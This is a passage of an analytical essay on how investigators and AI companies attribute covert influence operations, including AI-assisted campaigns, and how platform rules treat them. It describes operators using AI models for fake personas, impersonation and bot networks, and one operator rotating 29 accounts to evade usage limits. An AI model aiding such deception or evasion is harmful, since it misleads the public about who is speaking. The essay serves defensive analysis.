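Text is poor evidence of a sponsor because people often support a cause without being paid to. In the Bangladeshi operation that produced invented news, every story favoured the Awami League and some also suited Indian interests, so the content suggested two possible sponsors. Anthropic traced the work to one person in Gaibandha District but found no proof that the party had directed or funded it, and no evidence that any state was involved.

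Operators can also make somebody else look responsible. During a 2017 US Senate race in Alabama, Russian-looking Twitter accounts began following the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, which drew news coverage. The New York Times reported the following year that a group of Democratic-leaning technology experts had run a secret project in the race. According to the project's internal report, the group had used a "false flag" to plant the idea that a Russian botnet was supporting Moore. Jonathon Morgan, a researcher who took part, told the newspaper that he didn't recall the botnet claim and that other people had written the report. Whoever controlled the accounts needed only cheap profiles with Russian names to suggest Russian involvement.

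An account's history is harder to fake and can reveal more. In an operation Anthropic labels GTG-84002, one person used Claude to run a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. The user's standing instructions named senior United Arab Emirates (UAE) officials as the intended recipients of the work. The user also funded a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, and internal reports called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset". Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence.

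Naming an official as a recipient doesn't prove that the official ordered anything, because a consultant looking for work might name one too. The operators of the Malaysian platform, for example, pursued a contract with the country's communications regulator, and Anthropic found no evidence that they got it. If investigators had seen only a proposal addressed to the regulator, they might have mistaken a potential client for a sponsor. In the UAE case, the funding makes a mere sales pitch less likely, although the published evidence doesn't include an order or a payment from the government.

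Investigators can sometimes identify the organisation behind an operation even when the usual links between accounts are missing. In GTG-84006, an operation aligned with the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, the users didn't share account infrastructure or show visible signs of coordination. But at least four of them worked for official media outlets of the group's political front, and they used the same AI agent platform and playbook. They also referred to committee approval and used the phrase "per our contract". Anthropic considered central direction likely but couldn't verify how much control the leadership had.

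### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standard for how US intelligence agencies word such judgements. Under it, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence is separate and describes how good the evidence is. An analyst could say with high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, because the evidence about coins is excellent.

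OpenAI and Anthropic use similar words but don't attach percentages to them, so readers can't assume that the agencies' ranges apply. Readers also need to check which claim a word qualifies. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* quotes OpenAI's judgement that the accounts promoting the International Burke Institute "very likely originated in Russia". That is a strong claim about the operators' location, but it doesn't mean that the Russian government was very likely the sponsor.

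Anthropic likewise uses "high confidence" for different kinds of claims. For the UAE operation, the claim was that it was connected to government officials. For the Russian state-media desks, the claim was that the users had passed Claude's output to state-owned and state-funded outlets, which doesn't establish who commissioned a particular story. In a separate case, Anthropic judged a surveillance operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria to be aligned with the Chinese government, but had low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than the agency itself.

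"Consistent with" is a weaker phrase, because evidence can be consistent with several explanations. OpenAI reported that some Korean-language accounts developing malware showed activity consistent with the UTC+8 and UTC+9 time zones. It said that the hours, language and themes were consistent with what security researchers know about North Korean hackers, but that it couldn't make an attribution itself. South Koreans also speak Korean and live in UTC+9, so neither the language nor the hours can distinguish North Korean operators from South Korean ones. That requires other evidence, such as an overlap with known attacks on diplomatic missions in South Korea.

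A claim that combines several uncertain judgements can be weaker than any one of them. OpenAI's June 2026 report connected the "Tech and Tariffs" users to a network of "likely inauthentic" accounts that were "also likely targeting OpenAI". If each "likely" meant 70% and the two judgements were independent, the chance that both were right would be 49%. They probably weren't independent, since accounts repeating the same invented complaint are more likely to be fake, but a reader can't tell from the wording how much this raises the chance.

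*Case study*, a chapter on an operation called Endless Mayfly, recommends combining several indicators and stating a confidence level, partly because operators can pose as someone else. Citizen Lab, the Canadian research group that investigated the operation, attributed it with moderate confidence to Iran or an Iran-aligned actor, which leaves open whether the Iranian government was responsible.

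### Joining separate views

The Central African case, GTG-04001, shows how investigators can learn more by combining their evidence. All Eyes on Wagner, a project of the investigative group INPACT, supplied the tip and confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic had the chats of a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital, including staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Anthropic judged that the user was Politology's local media coordinator.

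Neither group could easily have established all of this by itself, because outside investigators couldn't read the chats and Anthropic couldn't tell from the chats alone whether people were who they appeared to be. The final step, attributing the operation to the Russian state, relies on an assessment that the foreign intelligence service took control of Politology in late 2023. Anthropic calls the operation "state-directed", but its published account doesn't include an order from the intelligence service for any of the radio scripts.

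All Eyes on Wagner supplied the original tip and also confirmed the name, so if it had misidentified somebody in the tip, it could have repeated the mistake. Anthropic's private records reduce that risk because the group didn't write them. OpenAI was more cautious about Politology in the Dark Clark case. According to Antoniuk, it said only that the evidence suggested a connection.

A tip from OpenAI about suspected repeat offenders on its own platform led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation, GTG-54004, and the user who ordered tweets 50 at a time. Many of the tweets praised the energy secretary, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an electricity price rise, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election.

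The tip helped Anthropic find the account but not the sponsor. Anthropic doesn't know the user's real identity. It describes the work as "plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition" but has no evidence of government involvement. The coalition could have paid for it, but so could the minister's own supporters or a businessman hoping for a favour. Anthropic also said it had removed "the account and the organization behind it", although it hadn't identified the organisation responsible. It may have used "organization" to mean a customer account on its own service.

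For A2Z, the link came from published reports instead of a tip. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes a network of fake commenters on X and Facebook. OpenAI sampled about 150 of them. Many praised Azerbaijan's government, sometimes in reply to criticism of its human rights record. Others promoted the UAE as a place to invest, criticised Donald Trump or supported the National Rally in France. OpenAI thought this mix might indicate a commercial operation, since a government would have little obvious reason to pay for all of it.

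After OpenAI banned the users in early June 2024, their known social media accounts went quiet throughout the European, British and French elections. Some resumed posting in late August, and a few of the new posts looked AI-generated but hadn't come from OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an influence-for-hire business with more than 100 automated accounts and clients in several countries. The operator had Claude decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Anthropic thought the political messages were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but hadn't confirmed any state's involvement. OpenAI later linked this business to the actor behind A2Z.

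The dates are consistent with the operator moving from ChatGPT to Claude after the ban, but the companies haven't published evidence of when the switch happened or whether the operator had used both from the start. Their combined evidence connects the two operations to one actor but doesn't identify the clients. Azerbaijan's government benefited from the praise, but a company selling Azerbaijani gas to Europe might have wanted it too.

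Investigators' names for operations can make them seem more separate than they are. Microsoft had reported some of an Iranian network's websites under the name Storm-2035. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) added the ChatGPT accounts that produced the network's articles and comments, and Meta confirmed an Iranian connection for an Instagram account. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) then described five ChatGPT accounts whose output appeared on assets linked to Storm-2035 or to another Iranian operation, the International Union of Virtual Media. One organisation might run both operations, or one contractor might work for two customers.

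Outside evidence can also correct a company's mistakes. OpenAI first placed Stop News in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because it seemed to have partnered with websites based in Britain. VIGINUM and open-source researchers later showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge, and OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two. The correction also cleared the websites' owners, who had looked like willing partners. In a passage quoted by Hybrid CoE, Pamment and Smith argue that companies and governments need capable outside researchers to make their attributions look objective, and should therefore share information with those researchers.

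### Real writers, real outlets and hired firms

Investigators have more difficulty identifying a sponsor when the person readers see is real. Peace Data, which Facebook and Twitter exposed in September 2020, posed as an independent left-wing news site. Its editors were invented, with computer-generated faces, but the site hired real freelance journalists, including Americans, who wrote under their own names. The journalists apparently didn't know who they were working for.

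An investigator looking into one of these freelancers would have found an ordinary work history and sincere opinions. The freelancer could have identified only an editor who didn't exist. Facebook, acting on information from the FBI, connected Peace Data to people associated with past activity by the Internet Research Agency, but it didn't say that the Russian government had ordered the operation. Pamment and Smith note that the agency wasn't state-owned, although it probably acted on the state's behalf or instructions, and that this distinction let President Putin keep his distance.

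In the Tenet Media case, prosecutors traced the company's funding to its alleged sponsor, RT. In September 2024, the US Justice Department charged two RT employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, with conspiring to launder money and to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign principals to disclose it. Prosecutors alleged that RT had secretly sent nearly $10 million through foreign shell companies to a Tennessee firm, widely identified as Tenet Media. The firm's videos had received more than 16 million views on YouTube.

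The firm paid well-known American commentators, including Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson. They said they were victims and hadn't known about the Russian money, and prosecutors didn't accuse them of a crime. According to the indictment, two commentators had been told the money came from a wealthy European banker, "Eduard Grigoriann", who didn't exist. Prosecutors also alleged that the firm's founders privately called their backers "the Russians", but didn't charge the founders in that indictment.

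Many of the commentators' opinions were presumably genuine, since they had built their audiences before RT began funding them. But prosecutors alleged that Afanasyeva also asked for particular coverage, such as videos blaming Ukraine for the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. Checking the videos couldn't have separated paid-for coverage from opinions the commentators would have expressed anyway.

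Kalashnikov and Afanasyeva were at large when prosecutors announced the charges, and no reported trial has followed. The payment records described in the indictment are far better evidence of a sponsor than anything in the videos, but no court has tested the allegations.

The Iranian operators who invented the seven journalists did the reverse and placed fake writers in real publications. OpenAI exposed their operation in October 2026 and named it Bogus Bylines. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) gives three of the names, "Ervin B. Hoskins", "Sophia Gonzalez" and "Michael Harrison", and reports that most of the seven had biographies placing them in the United States.

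Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under the seven names, in about a dozen outlets, between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The outlets' editors had chosen to publish the articles. Their websites had ordinary owners and no technical connection to Iran that would explain why the articles appeared there. Someone looking for a shared server or a burst of fake accounts might have found nothing, or might have wrongly concluded that the outlets were working for Iran.

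OpenAI didn't name the outlets, which spares editors who may have been deceived but makes the articles harder for readers to find and check. It also didn't identify the people or organisation responsible, attributing the operation only to operators who appeared to be in Iran. The name "Michael Harrison" had already attracted attention in March, when Meta disrupted an Iranian campaign. The reuse suggests a connection between the two cases, but somebody else could easily copy a name that has appeared in print.

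When a sponsor hires a firm, investigators may identify the company and its staff and still not know the client, as with the French agency behind GTG-54002. Anthropic saw signs that one or more of the agency's customers had an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but couldn't confirm who had commissioned the articles. The client may never have used the agency's AI account, visited its server or posted on social media. The best evidence would be a contract, an invoice or a record of a bank transfer, which an AI company sees only if somebody uploads it.

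### Hamilton 68

Some attributions go wrong because people report a weak claim as a strong one. In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched an online dashboard called Hamilton 68. It showed the most popular hashtags and links among about 600 Twitter accounts that its makers connected to Russian influence efforts.

The list included accounts its makers thought Russia probably controlled, but also users who openly supported Russia or regularly amplified the same themes. Repeating Russian themes is contextual and behavioural evidence, which may show that an account is part of the audience or helps to spread a message, but not who runs it. News outlets still cited the dashboard in stories about "Russian bots" promoting American hashtags, so a true news story shared by conservative Americans could appear to be part of a Russian campaign.

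The Alliance didn't publish the list, so outsiders couldn't check it. Twitter employees reconstructed it from the company's data and concluded that the accounts were neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots. The journalist Matt Taibbi published their emails in January 2023 as part of the "Twitter Files". He called the dashboard a fraud and said its list consisted largely of ordinary Americans, Canadians and Britons.

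The Alliance replied that it had never claimed all the accounts were bots or under Russian control, and that it had tried to correct journalists who said so. Earlier remarks by one of the dashboard's creators support this. In February 2018, long before the emails came out, Clint Watts told BuzzFeed News that some of the accounts belonged to sincere people who enjoyed promoting Russia, and that he wasn't convinced by the talk of bots.

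That answers the accusation that the makers called every account a Russian bot, but not the complaint about the method. A reader who saw a hashtag trending on the dashboard couldn't tell whether Russian operators or sincere Americans had pushed it there. The secrecy of the list made the problem worse, because someone wrongly included couldn't object. In 2019 the Alliance replaced the dashboard with a version that followed accounts openly connected to governments. It covered fewer hidden operations, but readers could check its attributions.

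### After the US closures of 2025

The FBI's information about Peace Data is an example of classified or law-enforcement evidence reaching a platform. In 2025 the US government closed or cut back several units that did this kind of work. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February, and the cybersecurity agency CISA placed on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation, the successor to the Global Engagement Center. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core work elsewhere.

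Officials argued that some of this work had threatened Americans' free speech. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the State Department's office of spending millions of dollars to silence and censor Americans. Hamilton 68 wasn't a government project, but it shows why some people had that fear, since it could count ordinary users' opinions as foreign influence.

The closures removed teams that could quickly bring secret evidence into public attributions. In October 2024, a fake video appeared to show someone destroying ballots marked for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publicly attributed it to Russian actors the next day. A local election office could have exposed the fabrication by itself because the ballots weren't genuine, but identifying the video's makers took other evidence. Such evidence matters even more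 when an operation uses authentic material and leaves no fabrication to examine.

Bondi's memo also limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. This might make it harder for prosecutors to bring another case like Tenet Media's, although they could still use other laws. An indictment can reveal to the public bank records and private messages that no social media or AI company holds.

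The government still has some ability to investigate. Its intelligence agencies collect information abroad, and Anthropic says it shares findings with authorities where appropriate. But Anthropic may now get less information from the government. It attributes none of the nine influence cases in its September 2026 report to a government tip. Seven came from its own detection or investigations, one from All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI. These are selected cases, and there is no comparable set from before the closures, so they can't show how many tips have disappeared.

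## Rules about conduct and the legitimate users they can catch

A company that bans an operation's accounts needs a rule that the operators have broken. If the operators have shared only accurate articles, the rule has to cover how they behave. Such a rule could also catch honest people who write under pseudonyms, hand out scripts or work for clients they don't name.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta prohibit

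Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has one section on disinformation and another on "Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The disinformation section deals mainly with false or misleading content. The section on campaigns applies even when the content is true. Among other things, it bans:

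- fake people, accounts or outlets that mislead others about where a message comes from or how many people agree with it;
- hiding who sponsors content meant to influence the public or officials;
- spreading content through supposedly independent sites or accounts to hide their common source;
- seeding the sources that search engines and AI systems use with material that misrepresents its origin or independence.

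Malaysia Pulse would have broken the first of these rules even if every article on the site had been accurate.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are less specific. They ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", along with political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. They don't mention coordination or hidden sponsorship, so OpenAI would have to treat a campaign like Data Center Bandwagon as deceit or impersonation. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* does ban fake comments, fake voter letters and other "astroturfed activity", meaning simulated grassroots support. But it lists these as examples of campaigning for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and a complaint about electricity prices isn't obviously that kind of campaigning.

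Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy is mainly about identity. It bans networks of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups under common control that deceive people about who is behind them or help their operators evade other rules. Meta reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for sophisticated cases in which false identities are central and the operators work to avoid detection or appear authentic. It describes its enforcement as "agnostic of content or ideology". The one exception is that a government that blocks social media may not use official accounts to deny the use of force in an attack on another country.

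| | False or misleading content | Identity and sponsorship | Coordination and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misleading claims about people or events; false health, science or election information | Fake personas and outlets; impersonation; hidden sponsors | Networks posing as independent sources; malicious activity across several accounts |
| OpenAI | Deceit and fraud, in general terms | Impersonation; fake endorsements and comments | No clause on coordination; a ban on campaign messaging at scale |
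| Meta | The clause on governments that deny using force | Accounts, pages and groups that deceive people about identity or origin | Networks under common control |

These differences matter when the speakers are real people. In the Tenet Media case, prosecutors alleged that RT secretly paid for the American commentators' videos. Meta's rule might not apply if the commentators used only their own accounts. Anthropic's clause on hidden sponsors would still cover anyone who knowingly used Claude for such a scheme.

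### The European and French definitions

In *The threat landscape*, the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, defines foreign information manipulation and interference as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must also be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. The EEAS's earlier paper proposing this definition, *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021), treats false facts as just one form of manipulation, alongside fake accounts, fake websites and harassment. EU DisinfoLab (2023) observes that the wording shifts attention from content to behaviour.

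France adds a test of content. VIGINUM's *Défis et opportunités de l'intelligence artificielle dans la lutte contre les manipulations* quotes the legal definition of foreign digital interference that the agency applies. An operation must meet four criteria:

- a foreign state or other foreign entity takes part, directly or indirectly;
- the distribution is deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated;
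- the operation spreads allegations of fact that are "manifestly inaccurate or misleading" (*manifestement inexactes ou trompeuses*);
- those allegations could harm the nation's fundamental interests.

Suppose a foreign ministry secretly runs forty websites with names like "Lyon Courier". Each site presents itself as a local newspaper and republishes only genuine news agency reports about French hospital closures.

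The network fits the EU definition fairly easily. The fake newspapers are manipulative, and one ministry coordinates them. The EEAS calls intent one of the hardest things to prove, but suggests that repeated use of several techniques helps establish it. An investigator would still have to argue that the network could harm political processes, though that phrase is broad enough to cover most political campaigns.

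The French definition is harder to satisfy because the articles are accurate. An investigator could argue that "Lyon Courier" is itself a false claim, or that forty sites full of closures give a misleading picture of French hospitals. Both arguments stretch the text. The decree concerns the allegations the operation spreads, and a slanted selection is rarely *manifestly* misleading, since readers can't see the stories the sites left out. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council limited similar words in a law on false election information to claims that someone can objectively show to be false, and excluded opinions, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations.

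VIGINUM might still find the network, because its analysts start with behaviour. According to Confrontations Europe (2024), the agency focuses mainly on foreign actors' behaviour and infrastructure. Gabriel Ferriol, then its head, told Opexnews that analysts first look for signs such as an account that is active around the clock or posts ten tweets in three minutes. They then investigate some cases further and test them against the four criteria. In the Portal Kombat case, VIGINUM found inaccurate and misleading narratives among the copied material. If a network relayed only sound reporting, analysts could flag its behaviour but find that it didn't meet the criteria.

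The content test also protects the public. VIGINUM is a government agency that is allowed to automatically process personal data from public posts, and without the test it could more easily treat accurate but embarrassing reporting as interference. This risk is a good reason to limit a state agency's powers, but a weaker reason for a private company to allow fake newspapers.

### Four users under one rule

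Suppose a company adopts a rule based on Anthropic's clauses, under which users may not mislead an audience about who is speaking, who is paying or how many people agree. Four kinds of user could attract its attention:

| User | What looks suspicious | What would settle the matter | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exile newsroom translating under pseudonyms | False names, VPNs, readers in another country | Whether real journalists do the work and the outlet is open about what it is | The editors; sometimes their funders |
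| Campaign group handing out posts | Many similar messages | Whether the people posting exist and chose to post | The group; partly the social media platform |
| Public-relations firm with an undisclosed client | Text written for someone else to sign | Whether the published version hides the client | The firm, the client and whoever signs the text |
| State-run front | Possibly nothing | Whether a government controls or secretly funds it | The government, the front's managers and perhaps a bank |

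The newsroom's reporters hide their names, but if the outlet says it is an exile newsroom whose staff use pseudonyms for safety, readers still know what kind of source they are reading. It would mislead them if it gave a reporter in Berlin an invented life in Tehran. Foreign funding doesn't by itself make an outlet deceptive, because the outlet can accept a government grant, disclose it and still make its own editorial decisions.

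Location is also a poor guide to deception. Meta classifies coordinated inauthentic behaviour as foreign interference when the operators and their audience are in different countries. An exile newsroom always meets that condition, so Meta has to establish deception separately.

The operation linked to the exiled Iranian group MEK would break the rule for other reasons. Anthropic found that the users behind it had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in conversations with his contacts. They also presented AI-generated avatars as average Iranians and kept the movement's name out of their first Instagram posts. Some of the material on those accounts may have been true, but the people reading it couldn't tell whom they were dealing with.

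The campaign group could be a union that gives 200 members a suggested post about hospital cuts. If the members agree with it and publish it from their own accounts, nobody has faked support. An AI company might see only one user asking for 200 versions of the same message, which looks much like the Kenyan operator's request for batches of 50 tweets. The social media platform can check whether one person controls the 200 accounts, but only the union knows whether the members volunteered.

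A public-relations firm may have good reasons not to tell an AI company who its client is. Readers know whose interests the firm's article serves if a mining company publishes it under the company's own name, but not if the firm pays a supposedly independent analyst to sign it. The draft may be identical in both cases, so the AI company can't tell which is planned unless the user says so. If the firm buys advertisements on Meta, it must also follow Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* standard for advertisers, which bans using inauthentic assets to deceive people about the origin, popularity or purpose of content.

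A firm with real customers can still run an influence operation. In two of Anthropic's nine cases, a working advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its ordinary commercial work.

The front can look the most respectable of the four. In the operation that Anthropic linked to UAE officials, the user created a front that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human-rights reports written by the state. The user also ghost-wrote two speeches as testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, making sure that neither mentioned the UAE. Someone judging by appearances alone would be more likely to ban the exile newsroom than a front with an office and named staff.

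### Vague terms and political speech

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek criticised the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in a 2020 article for Slate. She argued that coordination and authenticity are matters of degree, and that outsiders couldn't tell how Facebook decided which cases to act on. Earlier that summer, K-pop fans and teenagers on TikTok had encouraged one another to reserve places at a Donald Trump rally they didn't plan to attend. Most people would call that a prank, even though the participants coordinated and misled the campaign.

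Facebook acknowledged part of the problem. Gleicher (2020), then the company's head of security policy, wrote in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* of "gray areas" between acceptable and deceptive behaviour.

Meta has also changed its definition several times. One version covered only operators who "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", a condition Meta later removed. Earlier versions listed deception about an account's purpose, the popularity of content or the ownership of a page, while the current list names only identity and origin. Someone trying to follow the rule might not know whether Meta still prohibits a network that uses its real name but fakes its popularity.

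Defenders of these rules can answer that "misleading" is no clearer than "inauthentic". A company can also reduce vagueness by naming specific acts, as Anthropic does when it bans fake outlets and hidden sponsors. That seems better than relying on a broad word like "deceit", though Anthropic's policy also uses the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" without defining it. Published case reports help explain how a company applies its rules, but companies rarely publish the cases they decided not to pursue.

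A second objection is that private companies end up judging political speech. Rules about conduct reduce this problem because a moderator doesn't have to decide whether data centres raise electricity bills. But staff still choose which accounts to investigate, and they could look harder at one party's supporters than at another's. Anthropic may also tailor its restrictions for certain government customers, and OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners. Neither company's policy mentions covert influence as a permitted exception, but outsiders can't easily check what the individual agreements allow.

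A broad ban avoids some of those judgements but affects more honest users. Anthropic used to ban campaign and lobbying content in general. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban because it had also restricted legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing.

Anthropic has since tested how well its models distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. Its *Election safeguards update* describes 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, including requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or about one mistake in 600. These results are encouraging for ordinary campaigners. But a covert operator can send the same kind of request as a legitimate user, and helping with it would count as an appropriate response in this test.

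### The New York Post and leaked material

Rules about how people obtained a document can catch accurate journalism. On 14 October 2020 the New York Post published a story based on emails from a laptop that it said had belonged to Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. Twitter blocked links to the story and locked the newspaper's account, mainly under its rule against distributing hacked materials. The Post said a repair shop owner had copied the laptop's contents, and Twitter had not established that anyone had hacked it.

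Twitter had restricted a newspaper that was openly publishing under its own name, and at least some of the material was genuine. In 2022 The Washington Post reported that two experts had authenticated nearly 22,000 emails from a copy of the laptop's drive, though they couldn't verify most of the data.

Twitter changed the rule within days. It decided to remove hacked material only when the hackers or people working with them shared it directly, and to label other posts. Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, said blocking the links had been wrong.

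The revised rule is closer to a rule about conduct, and an earlier case shows why that helps. In 2016 Russian military intelligence released stolen Democratic Party emails through invented identities, including "Guccifer 2.0". A platform could remove Guccifer 2.0 for deceiving people about who was speaking and leave newspapers free to report on the emails. The leak could still serve its purpose, and a platform may not know at first who supplied the documents. Journalists would still have to decide whether the contents were newsworthy and tell readers what they knew about the source.

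### Responses short of a ban

A company unsure about an account can choose a milder response, but there is little research on how such responses work against accurate material. DITP's *Lutter efficacement contre les manipulations de l'information* (2025), an evidence review that French government behavioural scientists prepared for VIGINUM, found very few studies of foreign interference or partly true information. Most research tests ways of countering false claims.

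Source labels are the most direct response to a hidden speaker, because they disclose who is speaking and leave the article available. In a 2020 experiment, Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross showed people a misleading RT video on an imitation of YouTube. A label disclosing RT's Russian government funding reduced the video's effect, but only when viewers noticed it. After Twitter removed its state-media labels in April 2023, NewsGuard found that engagement with a group of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state accounts rose 70% over the next 90 days. Twitter also stopped limiting recommendations of such accounts around the same time, so removing the labels probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

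Labels also have to be accurate. Earlier that April, Twitter had labelled NPR, an American public broadcaster with editorial independence, as state-affiliated media, and NPR stopped using the platform. Platforms usually label accounts, so a label on Xinhua's account would not have appeared on its articles on Malaysia Pulse.

A company can limit bulk use without judging a message or identifying its sponsor. WhatsApp reported in 2020 that the number of "highly forwarded" messages fell by 70% after it limited users to forwarding them to one chat at a time. An earlier study by Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues found that forwarding limits could slow a campaign considerably but couldn't stop highly viral content. On AI services, determined users can open more accounts. The Bangladeshi fake-news operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, partly to get around usage limits.

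OpenAI's limit on campaign messages applies to everyone, including honest groups, even when a person reviews each message before sending it. Users may still use the model to help with a speech or talking points that a person will deliver. OpenAI says the restrictions are meant to give society more time to adapt to AI. The policy has long focused on volume. *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an employee, Kim Malfacini, as saying the company wanted to stop "scaled use", not campaigning itself. Enforcement has been patchy. When OpenAI's policy banned campaign material targeted at particular groups, the Mozilla Foundation produced some with an ordinary subscription in about five minutes.

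A company could instead check its commercial customers more carefully. Before an agency generates thousands of political posts, the company could ask who the client is and how the agency will disclose that to readers. This would help with the public-relations firm, whose draft doesn't reveal either. OpenAI already requires services that resell direct access to its models to get approval first. Customers can easily avoid such checks if they can get access elsewhere, and Anthropic has found fraudulent resellers advertising access to Claude.

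Facebook's checks on political advertisers suggest how difficult enforcement can be. Victor Le Pochat, Laura Edelson and colleagues (2022) examined ads whose buyers hadn't declared them as political. Worldwide, Facebook missed 61% more undeclared political ads than it caught, and 55% of the ads it flagged in the United States weren't political. Identity checks could also endanger an exile newsroom if someone stole the records. A press-freedom organisation might be able to vouch for the newsroom without giving the company the reporters' names.

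Platforms can also recommend a suspicious account's posts less often. Emmanuel Vincent, Héloïse Théro and Shaden Shabayek (2022) found that engagement per post fell significantly after Facebook groups and websites had shared two or more links that fact-checkers rated false. Facebook's policy relied on those ratings, so a network that shared only accurate articles wouldn't have triggered it. A platform would have to limit such a network's deceptive accounts rather than the articles, which honest people may also be sharing.

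Reducing a post's distribution can also do harm. Facebook limited the spread of the New York Post story while it waited for fact-checkers. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the company shouldn't have done this and no longer did it in the United States. Users who aren't told that their posts are reaching fewer people may not know there is a decision to challenge.

Notice and appeal give users a chance to supply facts the company lacks. A union can explain who its members are, and a public-relations firm can show that the published article named its client. OpenAI offers appeals, and Anthropic may warn or restrict users instead of banning them. Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert found in a 2019 study of Reddit that users who received explanations for removed posts were less likely to have later posts removed. This suggests that explanations help people who want to follow the rules,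 but a covert operator may use them to hide better. A company might therefore name the rule the user broke without revealing how it detected the violation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 100 accounts, of which 37 belong to operations and 63 to innocent people. Everyone appeals, and reviewers reinstate 90% of the innocent users and 20% of the operators. Only about six innocent people remain banned, while about seven operation accounts return. That would be a large improvement, but it depends on innocent people appealing. The exile newsroom might decide not to, since proving that its reporters are real could mean telling a company who they are.
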